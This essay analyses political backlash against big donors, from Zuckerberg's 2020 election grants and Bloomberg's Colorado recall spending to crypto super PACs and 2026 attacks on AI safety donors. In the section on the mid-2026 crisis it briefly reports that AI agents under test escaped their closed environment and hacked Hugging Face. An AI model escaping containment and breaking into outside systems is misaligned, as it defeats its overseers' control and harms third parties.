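In 2020, local officials had to run a presidential election during a pandemic. On 1 September, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, and his wife Priscilla Chan announced donations of $250 million to the Center for Tech and Civic Life (CTCL), a Chicago nonprofit, and $50 million to another nonprofit, the Center for Election Innovation & Research. They added $100 million for CTCL on 13 October, according to Ballotpedia's *Center for Tech and Civic Life's (CTCL) grants to election agencies, 2020*. Zuckerberg said the money was for voting equipment, protective gear and extra poll staff. The $400 million total was about as much as Congress had provided in emergency election funding.

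CTCL invited every local government that ran elections to apply, and it gave a grant to every eligible applicant. Lal and Thompson (2024), in *Did private election administration funding advantage Democrats in 2020?*, calculated that the median recipient county got about $0.81 per voting-age resident, which added roughly 10% to a normal election budget.

Critics called the grants "Zuck Bucks". A complaint to the FEC alleged a "hidden motive to increase Joe Biden's statewide vote". Scott Walter, who runs the conservative Capital Research Center, said CTCL's staff were former Democratic operatives, and asked how the press would react if the Charles Koch Foundation got involved with election officials (Ballotpedia's *Legislation governing private funding for election administration in the United States, 2026*). In June 2021, House Republicans demanded to know where the money had gone, since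 less than 1% of it had paid for protective equipment, according to Capital Research Center's *Deception & Misdirection* (2021).

The Center for Tech and Civic Life (2021) replied that its application form had no partisan questions and that over half of the grants went to offices with fewer than 25,000 registered voters. That figure counts grants, not dollars, so it doesn't show where most of the money went.

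The critics were right that Democratic areas were more likely to get a grant. About 65% of counties where Hillary Clinton won 75% of the two-party vote in 2016 received one, compared with about 30% of counties where Donald Trump won 75%. The gap came from who applied, because CTCL turned no eligible applicant away. Some Republican officials discouraged applications. Louisiana's attorney general threatened to sue parishes that applied, while its secretary of state encouraged them to apply.

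Comparing counties with and without grants would overstate the grants' effect, because the Democratic vote had held up better for years in the counties that received them. Lal and Thompson therefore gave more weight to counties without grants whose voting history resembled that of the recipients, and then compared the two groups in 2020. Their preferred estimate is that a grant raised the Democratic share by 0.03 percentage points, and they could rule out an effect above about 0.25 points. Their highest estimate of the effect on turnout was 0.14 points, excluding a simple comparison that they considered biased upwards. They also ran the analysis as if the grants had gone out in 2016 and found no significant effect, as they should if the method is sound.

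*Finger on the Scale* (2021), a report by the conservative Wisconsin law group WILL, found a significant rise in Democratic turnout in areas that received grants, but none for Trump. Lal and Thompson studied Wisconsin's municipalities separately and found no substantial effect there either. Their result seems more reliable, partly because they matched places on voting history and partly because WILL had taken a side in the debate and supported the state's later ban on such grants. But they measured the effect of extra money on election offices that already had working budgets. Grants to offices that could barely open might have mattered more.

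No state had restricted private election funding before 2021. Eleven did so that year and 13 more in 2022, and the total had reached 29 by 2025. Ballotpedia's *Laws governing the private funding of elections* lists 22 that acted under full Republican control and seven under divided government. The bans also had support beyond Republican politicians. Indiana's House passed its bill 93 to 0, and 73% of Louisiana voters approved a constitutional ban. In 2022, however, Michigan voters protected the right of election offices to take private money.

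In Montana, an official who accepts a banned donation can go to prison for up to ten years. Tan, Yoder and colleagues (2025), writing for the centre that had distributed $50 million of the couple's money, found that only a few of the states with restrictions had provided other funding. By July 2026, 57% of eligible voters lived in states with a ban, according to the Movement Advancement Project's *Bans on Private Funding of Election Offices*.

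When Lal and Thompson published their study in May 2024, 28 of the 29 bans were already in place. A rich donor, a close election and a plausible story about motive had been enough to make the accusation persuasive. If Trump had won, Republican legislators would probably have cared much less about who paid for ballot boxes.

The backlash hurt election offices and did little harm to Zuckerberg. The grants had already paid for the pandemic election, so the offices lost only a source of future help. The Center for Tech and Civic Life itself conceded in *Election Officials Made Democracy Happen in 2020* that private philanthropy "is not a long-term solution".

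The Horizon fellowships are the closest match among the things safety donors fund, because private money also pays for public work there. *Citizens United* protects a super PAC's spending from a similar ban but doesn't protect a fellowship, and a hostile Congress could forbid its members to host privately paid staff without proving that any fellow had changed a bill.

### Bloomberg and the Colorado recalls

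Colorado's governor, John Hickenlooper, signed three gun bills in March 2013, eight months after a gunman killed 12 people in a cinema in Aurora. The laws extended background checks and banned large magazines. Opponents immediately began collecting signatures to force recall elections, in which voters can remove a politician before their term ends. On 10 September, voters removed two Democratic state senators, John Morse and Angela Giron.

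Bloomberg, then mayor of New York and the country's best-known funder of gun control, gave $350,000 to defend Colorado legislators facing recall. NRA-ILA's *Colorado* (2013), an appeal from the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association (NRA), told supporters that he had gone "all in" and asked whether they had. The NRA also ran ads saying that Bloomberg was dictating Colorado's gun laws from afar. According to The Columbian, the NRA said after the vote that legislators should answer to their constituents and not to "anti-gun billionaires".

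Sunlight Foundation's *Did guns beat money in Colorado recalls?* (2013) compiled records in which the committees defending the senators reported about $3.5 million, against about $606,000 for the other side. The first total counts some money twice, because one committee mainly passed funds on to others. Both totals leave out issue advertising that nobody had to report. Bloomberg supplied only about a tenth of the reported money on his side, and unions and the Democratic Party's state legislative committee gave more. The NRA's money also came from outside Colorado. Opponents targeted Bloomberg because voters already knew him, and a rich man from New York was easier to campaign against than a public employees' union.

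Bloomberg's gift can't have caused the recalls, since it arrived five months after the signature drives began. Victor Head, who ran a small business with his brother in Pueblo, was the initial force behind them. It is harder to say whether the attacks on Bloomberg decided the result. Morse lost by only 343 votes, so the attacks could have mattered there, but Giron lost by more in a district that leaned Democratic. WHYY's *Here's why politicians sway to the NRA* credits the commitment of the NRA's voters, who could dominate a small special election. The AI industry's super PACs can buy ads about a safety donor, but they have no comparable membership and would struggle to get thousands of angry voters to the polls for such an election.

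The best evidence of a legitimacy cost is that Hickenlooper asked national gun control groups to stay out when gun-rights activists tried to recall a third senator, Evie Hudak. He told USA Today, in an interview that the Sunlight Foundation quotes, that Coloradans prefer to settle their problems themselves. The governor had signed the laws, but he now thought help from their richest supporters would hurt. Hudak resigned in November so that her party could keep its narrow majority in the state senate.

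The laws survived. WGBH (2013) had reported before the vote that Democrats would keep the senate even if both recalls succeeded, and that critics considered the exercise a waste of money. Bloomberg kept giving, mainly through Everytown for Gun Safety, which was formed in 2014. In 2019 Everytown spent heavily on legislative elections in Virginia, where the NRA has its headquarters. Democrats won both chambers and extended background checks the following year. In Colorado, the state House passed three more gun bills in a single weekend in April 2024, according to a notice on the page for NRA-ILA's *Bloomberg donates $350,000 to fight Colorado recall efforts* (2013).

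Both states were already moving towards the Democrats, so these gains don't prove that Bloomberg's money worked. But a safety donor who judged gun control in October 2013 would have concluded that he was ruining it, and the gains show that the cause recovered from an embarrassing defeat without dropping him as a donor.

### Fairshake in 2024

Fairshake's main funders are the crypto exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz, which also helps fund Leading the Future. Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, was Fairshake's spokesman in 2025.

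The crypto industry spent about $130 million on the 2024 elections. Its biggest target was Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and wanted a crackdown on the use of crypto to evade sanctions. Fairshake's affiliates spent $40 million to help defeat him, according to the Washington Examiner's *Crypto PACs still targeting Sherrod Brown even after he softened criticism*. The Block's *Former Sen. Sherrod Brown defeats Jon Husted* (2026) gives a figure of $12 million, perhaps because it counts only part of the campaign.

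The network also spent about $10 million on each of three other Senate races, opposing Katie Porter in California's primary and supporting the Democrats Elissa Slotkin in Michigan and Ruben Gallego in Arizona (Protos' *How much Fairshake and its affiliates spent in your state*). It got the result it wanted in all four races. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, boasted that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". The lawmakers the network had helped elect later joined in passing a law on stablecoins, which are crypto tokens tied to the value of a currency, according to CNA's *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*.

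### Fairshake in 2026

Brown ran for Ohio's other Senate seat in 2026 after softening his criticism of crypto. He won, although the industry spent more against him than it had the first time.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crypto industry's total spending | about $130M | about $170M |
| Spent to defeat Brown | about $40M | over $64M |
| Brown's result | lost, 46.4% to 50.2% | won, 49.7% to 45.5% (97% counted) |
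| Win rate Fairshake claimed | 91% | 92% |

The last row is misleading if read as a sign that nothing had changed. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that Fairshake spreads small sums over candidates who are almost certain to win. In 2026 it won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but 10 of 18 competitive races, primaries included. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. The 91% for 2024 rested on the same practice, so the earlier success was probably less impressive than it looked at the time.

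After the spring primaries, White wondered whether crypto lost because of a backlash against technology money or because its opponents were strong, and thinks November brought a clearer answer. But public attention is a weak explanation for the November results. Only 3% of Americans in POLITICO's April poll had heard of Fairshake. More Ohioans must have learned about it by autumn, since Brown promised to take on the "crypto/data center crowd", but few voters elsewhere could have been punishing a group they hadn't heard of. Nor did voters punish candidates for supporting crypto. James Talarico, who won the Senate race in Texas, had an A rating from the industry's advocacy group Stand With Crypto. Some crypto donors had spent $1.4 million backing his Republican opponent.

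The national swing accounts for much more. Brown's margin improved by eight points between the two elections. Trump carried Ohio easily in the year of the first, and in the year of the second Democrats gained 29 House seats and seven Senate seats, by the early count in CryptoPotato's *Crypto PACs Lose Key Races After Spending Millions in Midterms* (2026). Big Republican spenders with no connection to crypto did just as badly. The Senate Leadership Fund, the party's main Senate super PAC, spent more than $558 million and lost its five most important races, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*, a Bloomberg News report.

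Fairshake's choice of targets had made it vulnerable to the swing. In 2024 two of its largest expenditures supported Democrats. In 2026 its network spent about $75 million supporting Republicans, $30 million supporting Democrats and $36 million opposing Democrats (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*). Republicans had pushed it in that direction. Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026) reported in May that they were furious it had not said whether it would oppose Brown, after they had promoted the industry's legislation. Its candidate in Ohio, Jon Husted, was an appointed senator running against Brown, who had already won three Senate elections in the state.

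Primaries are a better test for a backlash than the general election because a swing between the parties doesn't affect them. Crypto groups spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and runoffs, and 64% of it went to the winning side. Their worst failure was in the Illinois Senate primary, where they spent $10.3 million trying to stop Juliana Stratton. CNA reported that some progressive candidates also successfully attacked their opponents over crypto ties. Exposure of those ties may therefore have lost the industry a few Democratic nominations, but the swing and a bad choice of allies probably explain most of its November results.

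The industry's reputation with politicians suffered more visibly. Gallego, who had received about $10 million in support from the industry in 2024, said its leaders "look like a bunch of hypocrites". He pointed out that Fairshake had targeted Brown but not Susan Collins, a Maine Republican who had voted against the industry's main bill (IBTimes UK's *'They're F**ked'*). The head of one trade group now says crypto companies should "lean into both sides equally". The bill had already stalled in the Senate in September, so the election did not cause that setback. At least 50 incoming lawmakers still support digital assets, by one industry estimate.

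Gallego complained about how the donors had used their money, and his complaint would have carried less weight if Brown had lost. A network that attacks candidates and fails to defeat them has to deal with them afterwards. Public First has a small version of this problem in Alabama, where it spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a Republican primary. Marques then lost to the incumbent Democrat, Shomari Figures. Public First campaigned for Marques and not against Figures, so Figures may not hold a grudge.

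### Donors with a stake in what they want to regulate

Bloomberg owned no gun company and Zuckerberg sold no voting machines, so a charge of profiteering would have been hard to explain. Their opponents instead accused them of wanting power or a partisan result. Fairshake's donors, by contrast, were widely known to want rules that suited their businesses, so exposing that motive caused little scandal.

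Anthropic's employees fit neither description, because they fund support for rules that would bind a company many of them partly own. A closer comparison would be a gun manufacturer who funded Colorado's magazine limit. Nobody could have dismissed him as a New Yorker who knew nothing about guns, and his support might have persuaded some gun owners. But opponents would have immediately asked which of his products the limit spared.

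AI regulation could make a donor who owns shares in an AI company richer or poorer. Suppose an Anthropic researcher holds $10 million in shares. A rule that reduces the company's value by 5% costs her $500,000, and a rule that hurts competitors enough to raise it by 5% earns her the same amount. An opponent can truthfully say that she has a large stake in the law without working out whether she gains or loses. She can answer only by discussing the details of a particular bill, which takes longer than making the accusation.

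White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counts Anthropic's side as part of the industry, as the Campaign Legal Center does, and describes Manny Rutinel's victory in Colorado as a win for the "Anthropic-backed" faction of AI money. The boundary of the industry is even harder to draw in the case of Chris Larsen, who co-founded Ripple, one of Fairshake's main funders, and whose own super PAC spent $977,000 on Rutinel. A voter angry about crypto money in politics could fairly object to Larsen, whatever his views on AI.

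Foundations and donors with no shares in AI companies are in a position closer to Bloomberg's, so the Colorado case applies more to them than to Anthropic's staff. None of the three cases shows whether a financial stake makes a backlash worse.

### Donors nobody remembers

Like Zuckerberg, the Schwarzenegger Institute at the University of Southern California, named after the former Republican governor, funded election grants in 2020. Its programme, which Lal and Thompson mention in a footnote, was worth about $2.5 million and drew no comparable backlash. It was less than a hundredth the size of Zuckerberg's, and Schwarzenegger belonged to the party that wrote most of the bans, so it is impossible to tell which difference protected it.

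Other large gifts have passed with little protest. Michael Bloomberg gave $116 million to help Democrats in the 2026 midterms, according to the news service he owns, and nobody has blamed him for costing them a seat. The $10 million he spent supporting Micah Lasher in New York drew far less anger than the money behind Alex Bores. In California, opponents of a tax on billionaires, including the Google co-founder Sergey Brin, raised more than $375 million and outspent its supporters by 250 to 1. The measure appeared to be heading for defeat on election night, even though its opponents had an obvious financial motive.

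People who look for examples of donor backlash find the famous ones, which can make backlash seem much more common than it is. Suppose that 10 out of every 100 large political gifts provoke a serious backlash, and that people remember eight of those 10 but only five of the other 90. Then 62% of the remembered gifts provoked a backlash, even though the true rate is 10%. The cases of Zuckerberg, Bloomberg and Fairshake can show how a backlash works and whom it harms, but they can't be used to estimate a safety donor's chances of facing one.

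FEC records list everyone who gave at least $1 million to a super PAC in a given election, so a researcher could estimate how often such donors face backlash by drawing a random sample from that list before reading any news about them. For each donor, the researcher would then check whether opponents used the gift in advertising, whether allies asked the donor to stay away, and whether any legislature responded. The sample would still miss anonymous donors and people like Zuckerberg, whose $400 million never went through a super PAC.

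## What happened when AI became a crisis in mid-2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into outside companies' systems, and a danger that safety donors had paid people to study for a decade became front-page news. Attacks on the donors and their movement also grew. These months are the closest available test of whether political giving draws more backlash during a crisis. But they are a single case in an election year, and there is no way to know what would have happened without the donors' money.

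### From the break-in to Amodei's essay

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped their closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Two days later Ted Lieu, who had asked in 2024 what threat an AI law was meant to stop, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. He now called the danger "no longer theoretical", according to The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, put forward an amended AI bill the same day.

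On 28 July, 1,300 employees of leading American AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the government to slow down automated AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped organise it. OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode a year earlier. In late August, METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and the safety group Redwood Research published the first independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

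On 8 September, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The thread received more than 170 million views, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. Later that week, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development to give people time to learn how to control the technology. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also called for slowing down.

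| Date in 2026 | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents hacked Hugging Face | Incident |
| 21 July | Anthropic announces its second $20M for Public First Action | Money |
| 28 July | AI company employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" | Warning |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood report on the attack | Incident |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns | Warning |
| 9–10 September | Critics allege that a network coordinated his resignation | Attack |
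| By 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay | Warning |
| 14–15 September | Trump calls AI danger a hoax, and the Defense Department attacks effective altruism | Attack |
| 21–24 September | A memo against the movement circulates in the White House | Attack |
| End of September | Greg Brockman's withdrawal from Leading the Future becomes public | Withdrawal |

AI researchers had resigned over safety before without attracting much attention. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argued that the year's incidents had since made the public easier to alarm. If he is right, Coxon drew an audience mostly because of events that no safety donor had arranged.

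### The administration's campaign against effective altruism

On 14 September Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, that "the whole thing is a hoax" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) quotes a post in which he compared people who warn about AI to people who warn about climate change. He promised that the public would soon find out who the people warning about AI were working for, and hinted that it was nobody with America's interests at heart.

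The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X over a picture of Trump saluting. Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". David Sacks revived his phrase from the previous November, "Doomer Industrial Complex". Gold (2026) described in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* how the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

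Some of the attacks presented as recent were older. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) lists Pete Hegseth's line about "sanctimonious rhetoric" among the recent attacks, but Hegseth wrote it in February, during the Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic.

Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy of the memo and report in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that a Trump political adviser who does not work for the White House wrote it. The adviser claims that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and names Amodei among the people who built the network. The memo also names his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, whose husband, Holden Karnofsky, once led Open Philanthropy. The adviser calls these connections "the Anthropic knot", accuses the movement of putting "shrimp over families",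 a reference to its work on animal welfare, and brings up Sam Bankman-Fried.

The passages that Curi and Caputo quote are about beliefs and family ties, and don't mention Public First, its super PACs or Anthropic's $40 million. This is odd if political spending was what had angered the White House, because $40 million is easier to explain to voters than beliefs about shrimp welfare.

Press coverage ranged from reporting to ridicule. The New York Post linked Amodei and others who wanted a slowdown to effective altruism, which it called a "wacky cult". The Daily Caller used the label "The AI Doomsday Cartel". Opinion writers mostly attacked the movement's philosophy. The Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism* calls it a secular cult with ultra-wealthy patrons. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, compared concern about AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, arguing that in both an enlightened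 few claim the right to restrain everyone else. ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026) quotes his post at length. Sankar's argument resembles the billionaire capture charge, but he offers no evidence about donors.

Some critics came from the left or from inside the industry. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* argues that the philosophy, especially the version concerned with the distant future, gives very rich people a moral excuse to amass power. A Democratic donor who has invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that what effective altruists say about AI safety is "bullshit".

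### How the movement replied

Anthropic's leaders were already distancing themselves from the effective altruism label before the memo appeared. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she didn't identify with it, and Dario Amodei has said in interviews that he isn't a member. That distancing is a small legitimacy cost, but most of it predates the crisis, and Bankman-Fried's fraud is a more likely cause than any super PAC.

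The philosopher Peter Singer, whose 1972 essay on poverty inspired the founders of effective altruism, at first took the Defense Department's post for satire. He replied in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that the movement exists to save lives and prevent catastrophes. He cited an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that donations to the groups it recommends will save more than 340,000 people.

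The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement without directing it, treated the attention as an opportunity. Its head, Zachary Robinson, told AFP that "people are curious to learn about us now" (*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). He cited attendance at the movement's New York conference in October as a sign of recovery after the FTX collapse. Attendance measures enthusiasm among people who already like the movement, so it doesn't show whether Republican legislators have become harder to reach.

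Robinson also said that for many years global health has received much more of the movement's money than AI. That reply may soon be unconvincing, because Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026.

### The charge that the warnings were orchestrated

Parker Thayer began questioning Coxon's story within a day. He works for the Capital Research Center, the conservative group that had attacked Mark Zuckerberg's election grants. He called Coxon's thread the start of a well-funded public relations operation to help Democrats regulate AI. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026), published on 10 September, collected the evidence, and Sacks made a similar case on his podcast.

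The first clue was that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive about the resignation at 7:46 pm, 18 minutes before Coxon posted his thread. So he had spoken to the newspaper in advance, as people who resign in protest often do.

Three advocates for AI safety, including Encode's Nathan Calvin, reposted the thread within 15 minutes. An employee of Coefficient Giving was the 14th person to do so. *Follow the Power*, an opinion column by amuse on X, asks why they were all watching a dormant account on a Tuesday evening. But anyone who followed the subject had already had 18 minutes since the Journal's article to look for it.

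The critics also pointed to funding from AI safety donors. Good Ventures, one of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's organisations, had awarded Coxon a $20,000 scholarship in 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn finances, recommended $516,000 for Encode in 2025 and over $2 million for the AI Futures Project, whose leader also reposted the thread. The columnist concedes that no document shows Tallinn directed any post.

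The column adds that Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021 and that Moskovitz took part. It presents these investments as suspicious, but they make the theory harder to believe. The theory requires two early investors to have arranged for an employee to accuse their own company of gambling with human lives while it prepared for what investors expected to be a record stock market listing. They could still profit if the publicity led to rules that hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic, but that would be a roundabout way to make money.

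The most serious evidence came later from Pirate Wires, which had also investigated the sponsors of SB 1047. Two people familiar with the matter told its reporters that the communications firm DEY. Ideas + Influence had worked with Coxon on media appearances. The reporters also saw an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on 9 September. The firm's past clients include Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is well known for arguing that AI could cause human extinction, and Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher. When the Fox News host Bret Baier asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on coming forward, Coxon answered, "Not at all."

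That answer looks misleading at best. But the firm may have started helping him only after the thread went viral. If so, he could have thought the question was about the resignation itself. The firm's contract would show when it started and who paid. If a safety donor paid for a launch that Coxon presented as his own, the charge of astroturfing would have some merit, even though he believed every word. Asianet Newsable's summary notes that the report does not show that he made up his warnings.

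Several critics accept that Coxon was sincere. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel changed his mind about the story after looking into Coxon's past. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues that Coxon belonged to the movement before he worked at either company and chose his moment with its support, but still calls Coxon's fears "heartfelt". Coxon reportedly left two months before his shares vested, which is hard to reconcile with a financial motive.

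Obsolete rejects the charge, arguing that no astroturf campaign could get 100 million views on X in a day, and that the AI industry would have a better image if one could. This is a good reason to doubt that money produced the audience, but it doesn't rule out professional help with the launch, which is all the Pirate Wires evidence suggests.

The Stanford Review, a conservative student publication, made the broadest version of the charge on 29 October. It argued that effective altruists used the Hugging Face attack, the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation to build support for a slowdown. Its evidence was mostly former jobs, forum accounts and shared funders. It also called Anthropic the main funder of the Public First network behind Jobs and Democracy, but Anthropic barred the use of its gifts in elections and supplied at most 40% of the nonprofit's known money. When it said that Lieu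 and Obernolte took donations from Anthropic, it was probably counting gifts from the company's employees.

A sceptic could also question the evidence about the attack on the grounds that a safety donor paid for part of the investigation. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). But OpenAI had admitted the break-in five weeks before Redwood published anything, and OpenAI's president was funding the other side.

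### A better case that drew less attention

The student campaign Irreplaceable resembles astroturfing more than Coxon's resignation does. It launched on 28 August and offered organisers $2,000 a week to help coordinate walkouts at more than 100 colleges in October. Its website named no donors. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* reported that one of its strategists also worked for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), and that the founder of an AI safety fellowship had said the campaign originated there.

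Each organiser was to look after about a dozen campuses, so 100 colleges would need about nine organisers, costing $18,000 a week. The campaign advertised the jobs publicly, and the students who walked out would have been real, so any deception was in hiding the funder. Students might have joined even if they had known who the funder was, but they couldn't have known whose campaign it was.

Similar accusations predate the crisis. In the spring, The Dossier accused Humans First, which campaigned for strict AI rules as a bipartisan movement, of being a front for effective altruists. It noted that the people who incorporated the group worked for CAIS, which had received over $12 million from Coefficient. In April, Humans First appointed a conservative activist as its chair and announced that its progressive staff would leave to form their own organisation, and the newsletter treated this as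 an admission. The split doesn't prove that the coalition's members were fake, but the group's links to CAIS are a fair reason to ask who paid for it.

These cases involve pay, shared staff and undisclosed money, but the administration and most columnists focused on Coxon and Amodei. They seem to have chosen their targets based on how well known they were rather than on the strength of the evidence.

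Opponents can also create embarrassments for the safety movement. Taylor Lorenz and Tyler Johnston connected Leading the Future's nonprofit arm to an X account that posed as an AI doomer. According to Obsolete, the account posted a picture of an assault rifle with the phrase "we don't call 911" two weeks before an attack on Altman's property. If the connection is real, the industry's side helped create the extremism it accused the safety movement of encouraging.

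### Whether attacks followed the incidents, the warnings or the money

Anthropic announced its second gift on the day OpenAI disclosed the break-in. If either event had been enough to provoke a large attack on safety donors, the attack should have come in late July. The accusation of coordination came seven weeks later, one day after Coxon's thread. The administration's campaign began six days after the thread and within days of Amodei's essay.

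Warnings alone weren't enough either. "Pacing the Frontier" called for a slowdown in July. 1,300 insiders signed it, and groups with funding from safety donors helped to organise it, but it drew no comparable response for six weeks. Coxon differed from the signatories mainly because he reached more people, and Amodei mainly because governments and investors had to take him more seriously.

The timing therefore fits attacks following public attention, and offers little evidence that they follow donations, at least over weeks. Money may still matter over years, by building the organisations that opponents later attack. Thayer could trace Coxon's scholarship and Encode's grants in a day because donors had given for so long and disclosed so much of their giving.

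If the administration would have attacked Amodei's essay without any political spending, then that spending didn't cause the resulting harm to unpaid advocates. A donor who had given nothing to Public First in July would probably have faced nearly the same campaign in September.

### Whether safety donors or their allies withdrew

No major safety donor is known to have withdrawn because of the attacks. Whether the crisis made donors give more is less clear. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Public First Action had more than $50 million in cash in April, and the group announced its total of $80 million on 30 June, three weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. Coefficient committed $352 million in August, about as much as in all of 2025, but grants of that size take months to prepare.

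Other groups did raise money after July. Guardrails Alliance more than doubled its funds between June and mid-October. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that wants limits on AI and data centres, spent $6.5 million on candidates and announced another $1.1 million for research on how to talk to voters about AI (Riccardi, *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*). One of its leaders said it wanted to be ready for "more and worse AI incidents" in the coming year.

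Politicians who wanted AI rules didn't visibly retreat. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, distanced himself from Trump's position, and Democrats came to see AI regulation as a winning issue. Rob Flaherty, a co-founder of Tomorrow Together, said voters hadn't known which party to trust on AI at the start of the campaign and that Trump had since given Democrats the lead, though Flaherty has an interest in saying so. A POLITICO poll that Forlini cites found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, so the administration's campaign had not persuaded most Americans otherwise.

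The attacks may have damaged bipartisan support for AI rules. A 2024 survey by the Effective Altruism Forum found that 70% of effective altruists leaned left, which made it easy to portray AI safety as a Democratic cause. Some people told Fortune that the attacks could break up the emerging agreement on AI between the parties. A donor whose bill needs Republican votes could lose it even while public concern rises. A researcher could measure this by counting the Republican co-sponsors of AI safety bills before and after September, leaving out members who lost their seats.

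The Democratic Party has also moved against outside money. In November its national committee presented a rule for the 2028 presidential primaries, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*. To take part in the party's official debates, candidates must agree to denounce certain advertisements that super PACs or 501(c)(4)s buy to help them or attack their rivals. Advertisements that deal only with policy are exempt. The rule covers every industry rather than singling out AI donors, but it would make it awkward for Public First to support a presidential primary candidate as it supported Alex Bores.

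### No known official inquiry into safety donors

When Trump promised that people would "find out" who was behind the warnings, he sounded as if he were announcing an investigation. As of early December, however, no congressional subpoena over the political giving of Moskovitz, Tallinn, Coefficient or Public First Action appears to have been made public. Ted Cruz's 2024 letter to RAND remains the closest thing to one.

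House Republicans had shown they were willing to investigate other donors. The Ways and Means Committee subpoenaed groups tied to Neville Roy Singham's funding network (Dorgan 2026, *Singham-linked nonprofits fight House subpoenas, accuse lawmakers of McCarthy-era ‘witch hunt’*). The Oversight Committee subpoenaed the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a nonprofit that had paid political influencers (House Oversight Committee, *Comer Subpoenas Sixteen Thirty Fund Documents Related to Dark Money Operation*).

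No similar case against safety donors has appeared, which is mildly reassuring for them. But an inquiry that began in September 2026 might not be public yet, since the committee first asked the Sixteen Thirty Fund for documents in November 2025 and didn't issue its subpoena until months later. Republicans should lose control of House committees in January because of Democratic gains in the midterms, so they have little time left to start an inquiry.

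### The industry network's retreat

The clearest withdrawals were on the industry side. In mid-July Axios suggested that the biggest spending by AI groups might still be to come. By 26 October, however, Leading the Future's network had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races and reported $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis for The Intercept. Sledge found that only 5% of direct spending by the AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. He quotes Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, who said the companies had underestimated how much people despised data centres and AI systems "that no one asked for".

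Jeff Hauser, who runs a left-leaning group opposed to corporate influence, gave a similar explanation in newmoney's *Γιατί το super PAC της AI δεν καταφέρνει να επηρεάσει την πολιτική*, a Greek article relaying MarketWatch's reporting. He thought Leading the Future had meant to copy Fairshake but found that candidates no longer wanted its support. Hauser and Claypool both oppose the network, and Leading the Future did not answer The Intercept's questions.

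Brockman decided to withhold a second $25 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation to an AI super PAC*. His decision followed criticism from OpenAI employees. The gift would have added a third to the roughly $76 million that the main super PAC had received by mid-October. Outside the company, QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, the website of a campaign by more than 50 organisations, asked politicians to refuse Leading the Future's money and said there was "no higher priority than making LTF toxic".

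The network's retreat after the loss was a choice, since it ended the campaign with more cash than it had used in the general election. The retreat was only partial. On 16 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, Leading the Future announced a $2 million advertising campaign for Republican Senate candidates in four states. Its Republican arm also spent more than $500,000 on each of two House candidates, in North Carolina and Montana, who lost to Democrats (Daily Caller News Foundation).

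One race partly explains the contrast between the primaries and the general election. Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) on Bores's race. Neither side faced an opponent it cared about as much in the general election. Sledge's 5% figure covers both networks, so Public First also avoided most close races, even though it was on the more popular side. It may have wanted to keep friends in both parties, which would also explain some of Leading the Future's caution.

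The two networks together spent $52.6 million on safe seats, according to a New York Times analysis cited by Common Dreams. Backing likely winners is a normal way to gain access, whether or not there is a scandal.

### How 2026 compares with 2023

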